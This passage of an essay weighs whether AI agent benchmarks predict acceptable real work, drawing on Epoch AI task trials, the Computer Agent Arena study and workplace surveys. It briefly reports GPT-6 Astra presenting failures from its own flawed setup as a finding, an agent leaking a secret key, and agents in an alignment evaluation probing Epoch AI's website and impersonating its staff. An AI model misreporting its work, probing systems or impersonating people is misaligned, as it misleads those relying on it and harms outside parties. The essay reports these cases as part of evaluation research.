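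In two of the failures, the models lacked the judgment of someone experienced in the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. Someone experienced with such experiments would have suspected the setup first. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but it put so much information in its own that the main point was hard to find. Epoch AI's designer produced a simple chart from the same task.

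In both cases the agent could do the technical work. The leading models did best on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to interpret results or pick up a style from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. A model can therefore reach 65% by meeting the easier rubric items, and the remaining 35% may take much longer than you would expect from the score.

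For a rough comparison, one run of Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 had a partial score of 68.31% and completed 31.43% of the tasks. If partial credit had turned into finished work at the same rate at Epoch AI, a leading model should have produced about three acceptable results out of 11, with less than a 2% chance of producing none. The two rubrics aren't equivalent, but this suggests that satisfying a demanding colleague is harder than meeting a benchmark's last few checkpoints.

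The sample is very small, though. A model whose work was good enough 20% of the time would still fail all 11 tasks about 9% of the time. The tasks also come from one research organisation, whose staff do more open-ended work than most office workers. And Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If that task had stayed in as a twelfth, with full marks and equal weight, the model would have averaged about 68%, with one acceptable result instead of none. Removing solved tasks helps identify what agents still can't do, but it makes the score a poor estimate of their ability across the work as a whole.

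Epoch AI now partly automates that chart-making step, which supports Hong and colleagues' explanation for AI's slow economic impact. An agent's work can save some time even if nobody would accept it without repairs. If a designer needs two hours to make a graphic, but only an hour and a half to check and repair the agent's version, the agent saves half an hour. Once most of its graphics need no repairs, the saving is much larger. A gain from 90% to 100% therefore changes who does the job, while a gain from 65% to 75% might change little in an office.

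The follow-up in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. So the highest benchmark scores available didn't guarantee acceptable work, even at the organisation that compiles them. The benchmarks may still rank models roughly correctly, since in October the leading closed models also did better than the open-weight ones on Epoch AI's tasks.

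### Agents judged by the people who set the tasks

*Computer Agent Arena*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, tests the ranking of agents more directly. Each participant chose Windows or Linux, set up the desktop with their own files or one of more than 600 starting arrangements, and typed a request. Two anonymous agents attempted it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The participant then watched both recordings, picked a winner or declared a tie, and said whether each agent had done the task correctly.

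The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing invalid submissions and very weak models. The votes came from 1,058 people and covered 12 agents. To turn them into a ranking, the researchers gave each agent a strength $\beta$, chosen to fit the votes under the rule

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}$$

and converted it to a rating of $1000 + 400\log_{10}(e^{\beta})$, as in chess. Claude Sonnet 4's rating of 1167 and Operator's 1064 imply that a user would prefer Claude about 64% of the time.

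The table shows the five agents that the study also ranks on other benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web is a live-web test from Xue and colleagues.

| Agent | Arena rating | Judged correct | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
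| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

OSWorld's ranking of the agents is close to the Arena's, so Wang and colleagues seem to overstate OSWorld's case when they call the ranking reversals striking. Going by the study's leaderboard, the two rankings differ only by a swap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The leaderboard puts UI-TARS-1.5 above Operator in the Arena, but the study's chart of rank changes does the opposite. Using the chart's order lowers the correlation to 0.7, which is still fairly high. WebVoyager's ranking matched the Arena's much less closely, with a correlation of only 0.2. Its top agent, Operator, came third of the four in the Arena. None of these correlations is precise, because each is based on only four or five agents.

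In the more serious reversal, CoACT-1, an agent that writes code and calls tools as well as clicking, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld-Verified (about 60% to 43.9%) but did worse in the Arena. Users there judged 41.8% of its work correct, ten points less than Claude's. It was competitive on technical jobs such as debugging, but on general requests it often used code when clicking would have worked better. The 41.8% is based on only 110 votes, so the true figure could be about nine points higher or lower. Users also saw only the screen, so they may have rated CoACT-1 lower partly because they couldn't see its work.

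The requests help explain the changes. They averaged about 17 words and more often had no single right answer than tasks in OSWorld or the web benchmarks. When the researchers split 1,000 requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks, UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those that did. The researchers interpret this sort of shift as overfitting to a narrow set of tasks. That could mean training towards the test, but UI-TARS-1.5 may just be better at that kind of work.

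Short requests often omitted details such as a file's location. Agents could pause to question the user, but those that worked purely through the screen usually guessed, and their errors compounded. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were better at asking questions, which OSWorld gives agents no credit for. Users preferred agents that asked one or two questions to those that asked none or many. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the highest-rated agent, so some of that preference may reflect its general ability, but the pattern fits the idea that a good question is worth a brief interruption.

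This is still some way from a test of real work. About three-quarters of the participants were paid crowd workers, who had to think of a task for a borrowed computer and had nothing to lose if it went wrong. The agents are also from 2025, and the rankings of today's models may not shift in the same way.

### Damage that the score leaves out

*OSWorld 2.0* excludes side effects, such as the leaked secret key, from its completion score. This is useful for diagnosis, but anyone who looks only at that score could choose the wrong agent.

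Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 jobs but leaks a key in one of them, and another completes 80 and leaks nothing. If each completed job is worth \$20 and dealing with the leak costs \$5,000, the first agent loses its user \$3,200 and the second earns \$1,600. A benchmark that counts only completed jobs would still put the first agent ten points ahead. When a mistake this expensive is rare, a hundred test tasks may not reveal it.

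Agents sometimes harm people who have nothing to do with the task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but they didn't access any private data. A checker that inspects only the test computer would not detect these actions.

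Tests of side effects also don't reliably predict real rates. OpenAI reported a 2.4% rate of bad outcomes for GPT-6 Astra, but an ordinary user would probably see a lower rate. OpenAI chose tasks that provoke misbehaviour and ran the test without the automatic review and the rules about asking for confirmation that its products normally include. This harsher test is useful for comparing models, but an employer can't use it to estimate how many accidents to expect in a year.

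### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmark scores are becoming worse predictors of real work, because automatic benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks. Developers can use the same kind of automatic check to reward a model in training, which would make performance improve fastest on the work that is easiest to score.

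The Epoch AI work tests and two recent tests of research ability fit this view. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to discover a new machine learning technique, and compares their results with a technique from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, even after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

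*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a good study already takes a lot of judgement, so this result suggests that models can do much of open-ended work well, but not all of it.

The opposing argument is that people keep declaring a kind of work out of reach shortly before agents learn to do it. The completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled since June. Hall and Myers write that an empirical research task that seemed like a big deal in January 2026 now feels almost trivial. They also cite an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

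Scores have risen similarly on Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, a long task that agents carry out through a screen. They play the strategy card game Slay the Spire by clicking, and have to plan far ahead without help. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old and the models' training data may include a lot about it, so the researchers also tested them on its sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's, which is more difficult. Top human players win about 95% and 85% respectively. The models' skill evidently isn't all memorised, but each game is clearly won or lost, so Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect rapid progress on it.

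The distinction is not clear-cut. The agents did badly on the machine learning task even though its result was measurable. Hall and Myers also point to AI's rapid progress on very hard unsolved problems in mathematics, where an agent also has to invent a method. One difference may be how easily an agent can get feedback. It can check a step in a proof in moments, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. However, Owen and Bye tested only one technique, so the comparison supports only tentative conclusions.

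A gap between the two kinds of work seems well supported. Whether it is growing is much less clear, because showing that would take repeated tests of the same open-ended tasks over a year or more, and Epoch AI's two rounds were about a month apart. Agents could be improving quickly at open-ended work and still produce results that fall short of what people would accept, in which case both sides would be right about what they saw.

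Some of the disagreement is also about jobs rather than tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that they can do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. An agent could meet the definition and still be unable to do the job of someone who organises a budget review, because that person also has to persuade people to attend.

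### Evidence from agents in use

Data on what people do with AI at work are less common than benchmark results and harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. This shows that many people find the results useful, but not how often the work was right or how long they spent correcting it. The survey also covers AI in general, so the figure isn't a success rate for desktop agents.

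People also choose which tasks to delegate. A worker who finds that an agent is good at expense claims and bad at scheduling will soon give it only expense claims. The agent's success rate in that office could then be higher than its benchmark score even though the agent has not improved, which would make the benchmark look too pessimistic.

Asking workers to judge set tasks avoids some of that selection and can produce far larger samples than Epoch AI's 11 tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues base their preliminary findings in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* on thousands of such evaluations. But workers judging a finished document still can't see a problem that appears a week later, such as a double-booked room or a client who never received the file.

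A company could measure predictive validity properly by randomly assigning comparable jobs to several agents with known benchmark scores. It would record how often staff accepted the work, how long they spent repairing it, and what they had to undo later. Without random assignment, staff would give the hard jobs to the agent they trust most, making that agent look worse than it is.
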